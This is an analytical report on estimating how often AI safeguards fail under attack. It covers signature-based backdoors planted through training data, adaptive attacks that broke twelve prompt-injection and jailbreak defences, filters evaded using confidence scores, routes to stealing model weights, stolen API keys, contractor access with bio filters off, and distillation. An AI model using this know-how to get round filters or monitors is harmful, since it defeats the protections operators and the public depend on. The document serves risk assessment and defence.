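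The 15% is a reasonable starting point for an attacker who relies on transfer alone. It is too low for someone who can also query the target, because they can use templates or adjust the attack as they go. An attacker with an exact copy of the target's weights doesn't depend on transfer between models. They still face whatever the copy lacks, such as the operator's filters, hidden instructions and connected tools, so an estimator should test the attack on the complete system.

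### What a developer can learn from its own weights

Developers have their own model's weights, so they can use tampering to estimate the risk from undiscovered inputs. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack on 64 of 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own attack, which most of the researchers couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

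For a closed model, the result after light fine-tuning may therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what an attacker could get from it through inputs alone. The estimate was too low in five of the 65 cases, so it isn't a guaranteed maximum. All 65 models came from Llama 3 8B, and most were variants of the same eight methods, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would be.

The estimate will also often be far too pessimistic. For a model with representation rerouting, fine-tuning recovered 66% accuracy, while the best known input attack reached only 28%. A developer could report both figures, with 28% as the failure rate under known attacks and 66% as an allowance for attacks that people may still discover.

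### Attackers who touched the training data

Some attackers act before the model exists, for example by editing web pages that a developer later collects or by supplying training examples as a contractor. They may want to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

A backdoor produces the largest possible difference between the natural failure rate and the rate under attack. Suppose the trigger is a random sequence of 12 letters and digits, of which there are about 4.7 × 10¹⁸. If a service received ten million requests a day and every one contained such a random sequence, the trigger would appear by accident about once in 1.3 billion years. The person who planted the backdoor can cause the failure on the first attempt, from an ordinary chat window.

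An attacker who contributed a little data early in training may have less influence than one who contributed at the end. Rosati and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight, where each later harmless example multiplies the planted example's effect by 1 − η, and η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and 500 later examples, less than 1% of the effect remains, though it never disappears entirely. In experiments with a small language model, fine-tuning generally recovered material faster if it had appeared later in training. Someone estimating the risk from a backdoor should therefore consider which stage of training the attacker could reach as well as how much data they could supply.

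Testing can miss a backdoor completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for an attacker who trains the model, such as a dishonest company that trains models for others. The paper's general construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one.

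This result concerns people who can only query the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a person with the full weights and the training data can't feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. That proof depends on other standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover the large language models in use today. It also assumes the attacker controls the training process, which is far more control than someone gets by editing a few web pages.

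These proofs limit what an estimator can learn from tests. Suppose an estimator thinks there is a 1% chance that a supplier planted a signature-based backdoor. Ten million tests without a failure leave that estimate at 1%, because a model without the backdoor would be just as likely to pass them. To lower it, the estimator needs evidence about how the supplier trained the model, such as records that let someone else repeat the training and compare the results.

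## Judging whether the tests were strong enough

Suppose testers spend two weeks attacking a chatbot, and their best attack gets usable answers to 4% of forbidden requests. Apart from sampling and grading errors, that 4% is a *lower bound* on the success rate of the best attack open to someone with the same access, budget and knowledge. It sets no upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, so a low figure can come from a strong defence or from a weak test. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while a defender has to show that no attack works.

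A low failure rate is more reassuring if the test would have exposed most bad defences. Suppose 20% of new defences keep skilled attackers out, and a weak test passes all of these and 90% of the rest. A defence that passes has a 22% chance of being good, barely more than before the test. If a stronger test also passes every good defence but only 10% of the bad ones, a pass raises the chance to 71%.

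### Twelve defences that had looked strong

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that ordinary tests are weak. It reports attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after trying a fixed collection of old attacks or a general attack program with little computing power.

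The new attacks were adaptive. In each automated attack, a program proposed an input, scored the defended system's response, and used the most promising attempts to produce new ones. The researchers picked the method they expected to work best against each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
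| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check on the model's behaviour | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knew the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

With the older, fixed attacks, the rates had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

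These percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because the researchers were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The automated attacks on the filters used the filters' confidence scores, which many real attackers wouldn't see. An estimator can apply the results fairly directly to a well-funded attacker with grey-box access. For a hobbyist with a chat window, the results mainly show that the developers' own near-zero figures deserve little weight.

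### People against programs

The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI assistants in 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but didn't know whether a defence was running. They beat every challenge. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants succeeded in all of them.

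The 100% is a collective result, since one success by anyone was enough. Most submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% with one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting the rate was 1.9% without the defence and 2.4% with it. A defence that many attackers together eventually break may therefore still protect some systems against an attacker who gets only a few attempts.

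Adaptive tests with small budgets find weaknesses too. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on ten defences against prompt injection, using an automated attacker that was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, not which defence it faced. One defence, PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack on an assistant running GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. In the earlier study, an attacker with access to the filter's confidence scores succeeded 71% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so access may explain only part of the gap.

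Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that assistant, and one of them, Progent, also held against the adaptive attacker. Progent restricts which actions the assistant may take, so it doesn't have to recognise an injection. Ma and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested were either insecure or made the assistant considerably less useful.

### Questions to ask about a test

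A developer's statement that it used adaptive attacks doesn't settle the matter. Ma and colleagues recall a 2020 study that broke 13 defences for image classifiers whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the mistakes that had misled researchers about image classifiers. Most of their checks also work for language models, and a reader can put them as questions:

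1. Did the testers have at least the access of the attacker in the estimate?
2. Did they know how the defence works?
3. Had success levelled off by the time they stopped?
4. Did attackers with more access ever do worse than attackers with less?
5. Did the same attacks work when the testers removed the defence?
6. Did the testers use attacks that differ from each other, and count a request as broken if any of them worked?

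Knowledge of the defence can matter a great deal. In the MELON test, it reduced the share of failed attacks from 24% to 5%. Carlini and colleagues allow a developer to keep a secret from testers only if the developer can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A random key that changes with each conversation could qualify, but the general design of a filter doesn't.

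Testers can check whether an attack's success rate has levelled off by doubling its budget and seeing whether it succeeds more often. Even if it doesn't, a larger budget might still help. The automated attacker used against Data Sentinel scored poorly at first, then found a few partly successful inputs and improved suddenly. Testers who had stopped before then would have wrongly concluded that the defence worked. A plateau is more convincing when several different attacks reach it.

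More access can't hurt the best possible attacker, so if testers with more access succeed less often, that is a sign they used a poor attack. Athalye and colleagues found a common cause in image classifiers. Some defences leave a model's errors in place but make gradients useless for finding them, for instance by adding a step that has no usable gradient. Attacks that need only the model's outputs may then succeed where attacks that follow the gradient fail. Seven of nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018 relied on this effect, and the researchers broke six of them completely and one partly. Language models can show the same warning sign, as when ready-made templates beat a gradient search.

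The fifth question is whether the testers ran the equivalent of a control experiment, such as trying the attack without the defence. If the attack succeeds on 5% of requests with the defence and 8% without it, the testers have mostly learned that their attack is poor. They can also build a system with a known weakness and see whether their test finds it.

A test that uses several attacks should count a request as broken if any of them succeeds. If one attack breaks 30 of 100 requests and another breaks a different 30, an attacker who can use both will break 60, but reporting only the better attack's success rate would give 30%. Trying ten versions of one attack adds much less than trying a different attack, because the versions tend to fail on the same requests.

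One bad answer to these questions is more informative than good answers to all of them. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every item on their list. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers who treated the 2018 warning signs as conclusive, since useless gradients don't always produce those signs (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*).

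### How much access outside testers need

Independent testers often fail the first question because the developer gives them less access than some attackers have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers need white-box access even when the public will get only black-box access. With the weights, testers can use gradients, look for suspicious internal representations, and fine-tune the model to reveal abilities that its refusals hide. They can also test each part of the system separately. Suppose a product refuses 99% of harmful requests. A tester who sees only the replies may not know that the model alone would answer 60% of them and that a single filter blocks nearly all of those answers.

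Casper and colleagues also want testers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data and the developer's own test results. This helps testers check areas the developer didn't test.

The need for gradients is a weaker reason to give testers deeper access to language models than to image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Fine-tuning and separate tests of each component are better reasons for deeper access, because prompting cannot replace them.

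*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside testers, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, outline of the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
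| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling methods, filter responses | Deployment settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Gradients, internal activations, training with a custom objective, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

The levels are an interpretation of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code says that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but doesn't specify what access to the model should include. It mentions three standards, which Charnock and colleagues match to their levels: "best practice" to AL1, "the state of the art" to AL2 and "more innovative" methods to AL3. They interpret AL1 as the minimum for signatories.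 They acknowledge that others may read the Code differently and that using best practice or state-of-the-art methods doesn't guarantee compliance.

Actual practice was still some way behind in January 2026. Outside testers had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

The levels don't exactly match types of attacker. A tester with AL1 can switch off the filters, which no ordinary customer can do. But AL1 doesn't include token probabilities or fine-tuning, which some paying customers get. An AL1 test is therefore too weak to support an estimate for those customers, and the developer would need to give testers AL2. Testers need AL3 to imitate someone who has stolen the weights.

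### The case against deeper access

Developers worry most about leaks. A tester might copy the weights, reveal trade secrets or lose control of a list of working jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues answer that testers can run white-box tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. They compare such access with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors. Contracts can also penalize disclosure.

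These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure. Developers that can't yet build one could start with on-site testing.

Deeper access also requires money and staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days, so the testers may evaluate a version that never reaches the public. Charnock and colleagues suggest setting shared standards, so that companies don't have to negotiate every test from scratch, and reserving AL3 for cases such as a large jump in capability.

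Another objection is that white-box tests exaggerate the danger of a closed product, because its users will never have the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and lists as one of its advantages that the results match how the system behaves in practice. This is a good reason to run black-box tests as well. Whether white-box results exaggerate the danger depends on how the developer reports them.

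### Using white-box results as a safety margin

Some failures found with white-box access also occur in the product itself. If testers use the weights to find an input that causes a failure, they can send it through the ordinary interface to see whether it still does. If it does, anyone who obtained the input could cause the same failure, much as amateurs could copy the strategy against KataGo. It would still be uncertain whether an outsider would find the input.

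Answers from a fine-tuned copy are not failures of the product, because customers can't use that copy.

A developer might report the following figures for an imaginary chatbot.

| Test | Success | Meaning for the public product |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack developed through the public interface | 3% | Outsiders can achieve at least this |
| Inputs found with the weights, then sent through the public interface | 12% | These failures exist, but outsiders may not find them |
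| Fine-tuned copy without refusals | 70% | Rough allowance for a complete failure of the safeguards |

The observed rate for attackers without the weights is 3%. The gap between 3% and 12% is a safety margin for inputs that exist but that nobody has yet found from outside. If the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that outsiders will find equally good inputs before it can block them, the expected success rate is

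0.75 × 3% + 0.25 × 12% = 5.25%.

The 25% is a judgement, so the developer should state it with the result. If even a 12% rate would be acceptable, the developer can use 12% and avoid arguing about how likely discovery is.

The white-box figure is only a lower bound on what someone with the weights could do, and a poor white-box test might find fewer failures than outsiders do. A low white-box result is reassuring only if the test does well on the six questions.

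### Proofs that an attack can't work

To get an upper bound, a developer needs *certified robustness*, a proof that no change within a defined set can alter a model's decision on a particular input. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

One way to get such a proof is *interval bound propagation*, which follows ranges of values through the model. Suppose an attacker can set a number anywhere between 1 and 3, and the model doubles it and subtracts 1. The result must lie between 1 and 5. If only a result above 6 would cause a failure, no permitted input can cause one.

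The ranges can become much too wide because the method may not track how values are related. For example, if a number is between 1 and 3, subtracting it from itself always gives 0, but the method may calculate a range from −2 to 2. After many layers, the final range may be too wide to rule anything out.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested text classifiers against attackers who replaced words in documents to cause errors. One classifier was right about 87% of the time on unaltered documents and about 50% of the time under the best attacks tried. The paper did not prove that any of the classifier's answers would withstand every such attack, so its accuracy against the best possible attacker is somewhere between 0% and about 50%.

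*Randomized smoothing* needs fewer changes to the model. To check a picture, the system makes thousands of copies with random noise and records the share *p* that a filter flags as unsafe. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker changes the picture by a distance δ, the filter must still flag at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ)

of the noisy copies, where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the image example at the start. If *p* is 99% and δ equals σ, the filter must still flag about 91%. The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the two pictures overlap so much that the filter can't treat them very differently. In practice the system estimates *p* from a sample, so the proof holds with a stated confidence.

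With text, noisy copies of the attacked version overlap less with noisy copies of the original. Suppose the attacker appends *d* tokens, and the system hides each with probability β. Only copies with all *d* tokens hidden are certain to look like copies of the original, and their share is βᵈ. According to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), this kind of certificate can guarantee flagging for no more than a βᵈ share of the attacked text's copies, even if the filter flags every noisy copy of the original. With β = 0.25, the guaranteed share is 25% for one token, 1.6% for three, and about one in a million for ten.

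### How far proofs reach for language models

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certified a filter that judges text and images together. They replaced random tokens instead of hiding them, which gives better guarantees against appended text. The proof covered about three appended tokens on average, across the 100 of 400 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify. The filter had almost no certified protection against five or more appended tokens. If the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average fell to 0.33 tokens.

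Even this limited protection was slow. The default method took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end processor, and a version that took 44 seconds certified less. The filter also had to block an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies looked unsafe, so a harmless message could be blocked because about one copy in 20,000 looked unsafe.

These proofs apply to the filter's verdict. Certifying everything a chatbot might write is harder, and the attempts so far depend on further assumptions. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an early defence, holds only if a jailbreak always fails once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this condition is rarely met and proposed a probabilistic version based on how known attacks behave. That version is more realistic, but it can't guarantee anything about an attack that behaves differently.

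*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculated certified minimum safety levels for whole conversations with six language models. Measured safety under the strongest attack was 0.19 to 0.30 above the certified minimum on a scale from 0 to 1. The true worst-case safety could be anywhere in that gap.

Researchers disagree about how useful certificates are for security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that a certificate shows only that a decision is stable, and the decision may still be wrong. For example, a filter that labels every message safe would receive a perfect certificate. *Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a way out of the cycle in which a new attack defeats each new defence, and regards resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for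 critical uses. Both positions are reasonable. Certificates are most useful when something outside the model limits the attacker's changes, such as a form that accepts only a few characters.

An estimate should report the certified bound next to the measured attack success rate and state which changes to the input the bound covers. Delattre and colleagues certified 38% of their unsafe examples against three appended tokens and a small change to the image. An attacker who stays within those limits can therefore get at most 62% of the examples past the filter. The certification doesn't cover an attacker who can add a whole paragraph, so the upper bound for that attacker is 100%.

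## Estimating how likely attackers are to gain each kind of access

A conditional failure probability assumes that the attacker has a certain kind of access. To combine several such probabilities into one for the coming year, an estimator also has to judge how likely someone who wants the failure is to get each kind of access. These chances change as developers hire contractors, release models and repair security holes. They also accumulate when attackers can keep what they took, such as model weights. For example, a 2% chance of a leak each year becomes nearly 10% over five years.

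If a developer publishes a model's weights, the probability that attackers have white-box access is 1. For a closed model, the estimate should account for any plans to publish the weights later. Attackers also have less reason to steal a closed model if a comparable open one is available. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) expects sophisticated actors to obtain advanced capabilities even if governments restrict access to them.

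### Stealing the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins. It also sorts attackers into five classes by the size of the operation they can mount.

| Class | Typical attackers | Rough limit for one operation |
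|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

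Attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. Five security levels match the classes, so a developer at Security Level 3 should be able to stop attackers up to class 3. In 2024, RAND considered Level 5 unachievable without help from national security agencies.

The experts rated how feasible each method is for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings help a developer decide what to defend, but they can't serve as probabilities of a leak. They describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, and a method counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when further steps remain. Better security would lower the chance that any one operation succeeds, but the chance over a year would rise with repeated attempts.

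Estimators can also start from past leaks. RAND counts one certain case and one arguable case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. If an estimator counted both as leaks in, say, 30 years of developers' combined experience, the rate would be about 7% per developer per year, with a 95% range from 0.8% to 24%. That range may not apply to a company that doesn't share its weights, because both models leaked through people who had legitimately received copies.

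The public record also leaves out unnoticed and undisclosed thefts. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimator should therefore give secret theft its own probability, separate from that of a public leak. Secret theft also gives the weights to one organisation, which may or may not want the failure in question, whereas a public leak gives them to everyone.

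### Who the developer's security leaves out

According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the company's stronger set of protections for model weights, ASL-3, aims to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. One control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. If the weights took up two terabytes and the limit were 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 18 days, which would give the company time to notice. Another control requires a second employee to approve access to the weights.

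ASL-3 doesn't cover states that target Anthropic with new methods of attack, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines such insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's class 3 includes disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 doesn't fully cover even that class. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

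Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop the excluded attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on rud.is. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic recommends RAND's Level 4 for the whole industry, along with protection against insiders up to the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that this is a recommendation because Anthropic now argues that some costly protections only make sense if its competitors adopt them too.

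It is also unclear who counts as an insider. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the term doesn't cover employees of Amazon or Google, whose computers run Anthropic's models. Anthropic would then have to protect the weights from these employees, and its security couldn't be better than its suppliers'. The February definition might instead exclude those who can reach the right systems from the attackers Anthropic must protect against. They could steal the weights under either reading, so an estimate has to include them.

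An attacker outside the scope of a security standard can still be likely to steal a model's weights. Suppose a developer puts the chance of theft by attackers within the scope at 0.5% a year. If there is a 10% chance that a capable state makes the weights a priority, and a 50% chance that it succeeds if it does, the state adds 5 percentage points, about ten times the risk from all the attackers within the scope combined.

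### Stolen keys and bulk accounts

Attackers steal accounts more often than weights, though an account gives them much less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a loose group of criminals who stole companies' API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One member used programs to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in the code.

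A thief using a stolen key has the victim's good record and permissions, so safeguards that are stricter with suspicious accounts may not restrict the thief. rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several such attacks only by comparing many requests over time, and that the company is moving towards retaining data from its most capable models for 30 days.

Attackers can also open accounts in bulk. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with others ready to replace any that were banned. An estimate that assumes 20 or 40 accounts may suit a lone expert but is far too low for a customer of such a network. A well-funded attacker's chance of getting some API access is close to 1, so the estimator should focus on how many queries the attacker can send before the provider notices a pattern.

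### Contractors and trusted partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for defensive work. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (Cal-CSIC, 2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, says the programme limits misuse by keeping the model within secure partner and vendor environments. An unauthorised group gained access within days, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where to find the model using details that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. It reportedly used the model continuously but not for cyberattacks.

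Anthropic's August risk report describes what may be the same episode. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it, and nobody took the weights. The two weeks of access matter more than the quick response when estimating what attackers could have done.

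The same report disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, those biological filters were off for about 50,000 contractors, who exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, which marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and about 378 from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the testers' conversations chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

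This is some evidence that few contractors misused their access, but the review was weakest for testers, the group most likely to include an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, particularly as a tester. If five of the testers' 378 flagged conversations had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a two-in-three chance of missing all five.

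Anthropic's February report did not account for these contractors' access. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says finding this gap makes other unknown gaps more likely. Estimators should therefore reserve some probability for access routes they haven't listed.

Someone without an account might also use prompt injection to take over an approved customer's AI agent. Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with biological weapons. One of its reasons, according to rud.is, is that a dependable way of hijacking agents would already be valuable as a source of free AI for ordinary work, yet no large operation of this kind has come to light. The lack of such operations is reasonable evidence against a cheap, large-scale route, but weaker evidence against a single careful attack on one customer.

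### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker with many accounts can train another model on the replies, which is called *distillation*. The copy has different weights and may be less capable, but the attacker has white-box access to it and can leave out the refusals. Stafford's *Anthropic Just Published a Kill Chain for AI Model Theft* summarises Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this to Claude. They allegedly used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could also reach.

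Anthropic counts copying as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them clearly improves a model's performance in high-risk areas. According to rud.is, Anthropic's defences shorten or paraphrase the model's visible reasoning. When Anthropic trained models on the altered transcripts, the gains were clearly smaller in coding and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

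A copy's answers count toward the estimate only if failure includes any forbidden answer that an attacker obtains with the help of the developer's model, not just those from the developer's own service. In that case, the estimator needs a separate failure probability for the copy. Anthropic also warns that the risk multiplies if someone publishes a copied model. Everyone could then get the weights of a partial substitute that one group made by querying the original.

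### Combining the routes

To combine the routes, an estimator can divide the year's possibilities into cases that don't overlap and write

P(F) = the sum of P(*a*) × P(F | *a*) over all cases *a*,

where *a* is the access that hostile people obtain in that case. Take a closed model with only two cases. In one, attackers have only the API, and the probability of at least one failure during the year is 5%. In the other, the weights leak and the probability is 90%, since an attacker can then remove the refusals. If a leak has a probability of 2%,

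P(F) = 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90% = 4.9% + 1.8% = 6.7%.

The leak is unlikely, but it contributes over a quarter of the total. If the developer published the weights, the total would be 90%.

Now suppose the developer improves its filters and reduces the API figure to 0.5%.

| Situation | Failure through the API | Probability of a leak | Total | Share from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5% | 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
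| After it, if attackers don't react | 0.5% | 2% | 2.3% | 79% |
| After it, if attackers turn to theft | 0.5% | 4% | 4.1% | 88% |

The naive total of 2.3% assumes that the people who used to get what they wanted through the API will give up. If some of them try to steal the weights instead and the leak probability doubles, the total is 4.1%. The filters are still worth having, but they reduce the risk by only 2.6 percentage points instead of 4.4. If the leak probability rose to 6.9%, the filters would not reduce the total risk at all.

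According to rud.is, Anthropic says that stricter customer checks, limits on opting out of data retention, and defences against copying all make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. But most people stopped by a filter can't break into a well-defended company, so the doubling in the example is an assumption about a small number of capable groups.

### An opponent who reacts

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, raised this problem about a formula used by the US Department of Homeland Security:

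risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequences.

Engineers developed such methods for equipment and natural hazards. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker studies the defences to find the weakest point and may even read the risk assessment. If attackers avoid whatever the defender ranks as most likely, the ranking will become wrong as a result.

Their most useful example for AI concerns past success rates.

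| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeed (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both groups. In the bottom row, A seems four times more likely to succeed, because most of the attackers who tried B were ordinary. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If the new defences push attackers from A to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

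A developer could make the same mistake with its own records. Its logs might record many successful jailbreaks and hundreds of failed attempts to reach the weights. If amateurs made nearly all of the failed attempts, those failures are poor evidence of what a criminal syndicate would achieve after the jailbreaks stopped working.

In another example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Without any defense, a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can prevent 90% of the deaths from one plan or 80% of the deaths from whichever plan is used. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will use A if it won't. A defender who sees that B is more likely to succeed might defend only against B, which saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both plans saves 0.6 × 800,000 +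 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. AI attackers can often do this kind of check easily, for example by trying a jailbreak on their own account before they rely on it.

Others saw the same weakness. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists John Hall's contribution to the debate, *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory*. Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

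The counterexamples are valid, but the formula still holds. The formula that gives 2.3% also gives the 4.1% in the earlier table. The mistake is to keep the leak probability at 2% after a change that gives people a reason to steal. People still disagree about whether anyone can estimate the new probability well enough to use it.

### Deciding without knowing the route

Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst plausible case. In the earlier example, the developer might be able to split the same money between filters and weight security, which would reduce the API figure to 1.5% and the leak probability to 1%.

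| Spending | Total if attackers don't react | Total if the leak probability doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on filters | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Split between filters and weight security | 2.4% | 3.3% |

Compared with spending everything on filters, splitting the budget raises the estimated probability of failure by 0.1 percentage points if attackers don't react, so the access probabilities stay fixed, and lowers it by 0.8 points if they do. A developer who can't predict their reaction should probably split the budget. This choice depends on the range of cases the developer considers, and a developer who includes an extreme case will plan for that case alone.

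Game models also calculate which route an attacker would prefer. Suppose a criminal group values success at $1 million. An API attack has a 50% chance of success and costs $20,000, for an expected gain of $480,000. Theft has a 10% chance and costs $50,000, for an expected gain of $50,000. If better filters cut the API chance to 5%, its expected gain falls to $30,000 and theft becomes the better choice. If better security then cuts the chance of theft to 4%, theft loses money on average and the group returns to the API. If the developer then gets the API chance below 2%, both routes lose money on average and the group may give up.

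Such a model helps estimate when attackers would switch routes, but its inputs are hard to find. RAND warns against relying on the full cost of developing an attack, because a state that already has the tools and staff can reuse them for much less. A route that looks unprofitable for criminals could therefore cost an intelligence agency almost nothing.

An estimator can also avoid guessing what attackers will choose by reporting the worst access path available to each class of attacker. This may be a chat window and published jailbreaks for an amateur, and stolen weights for a capable state, with a failure probability of 90% however good the filters are. These figures don't depend on attackers' motives, but they can't be used to tell whether better filters reduced the overall risk, so they should be reported alongside the combined estimate.

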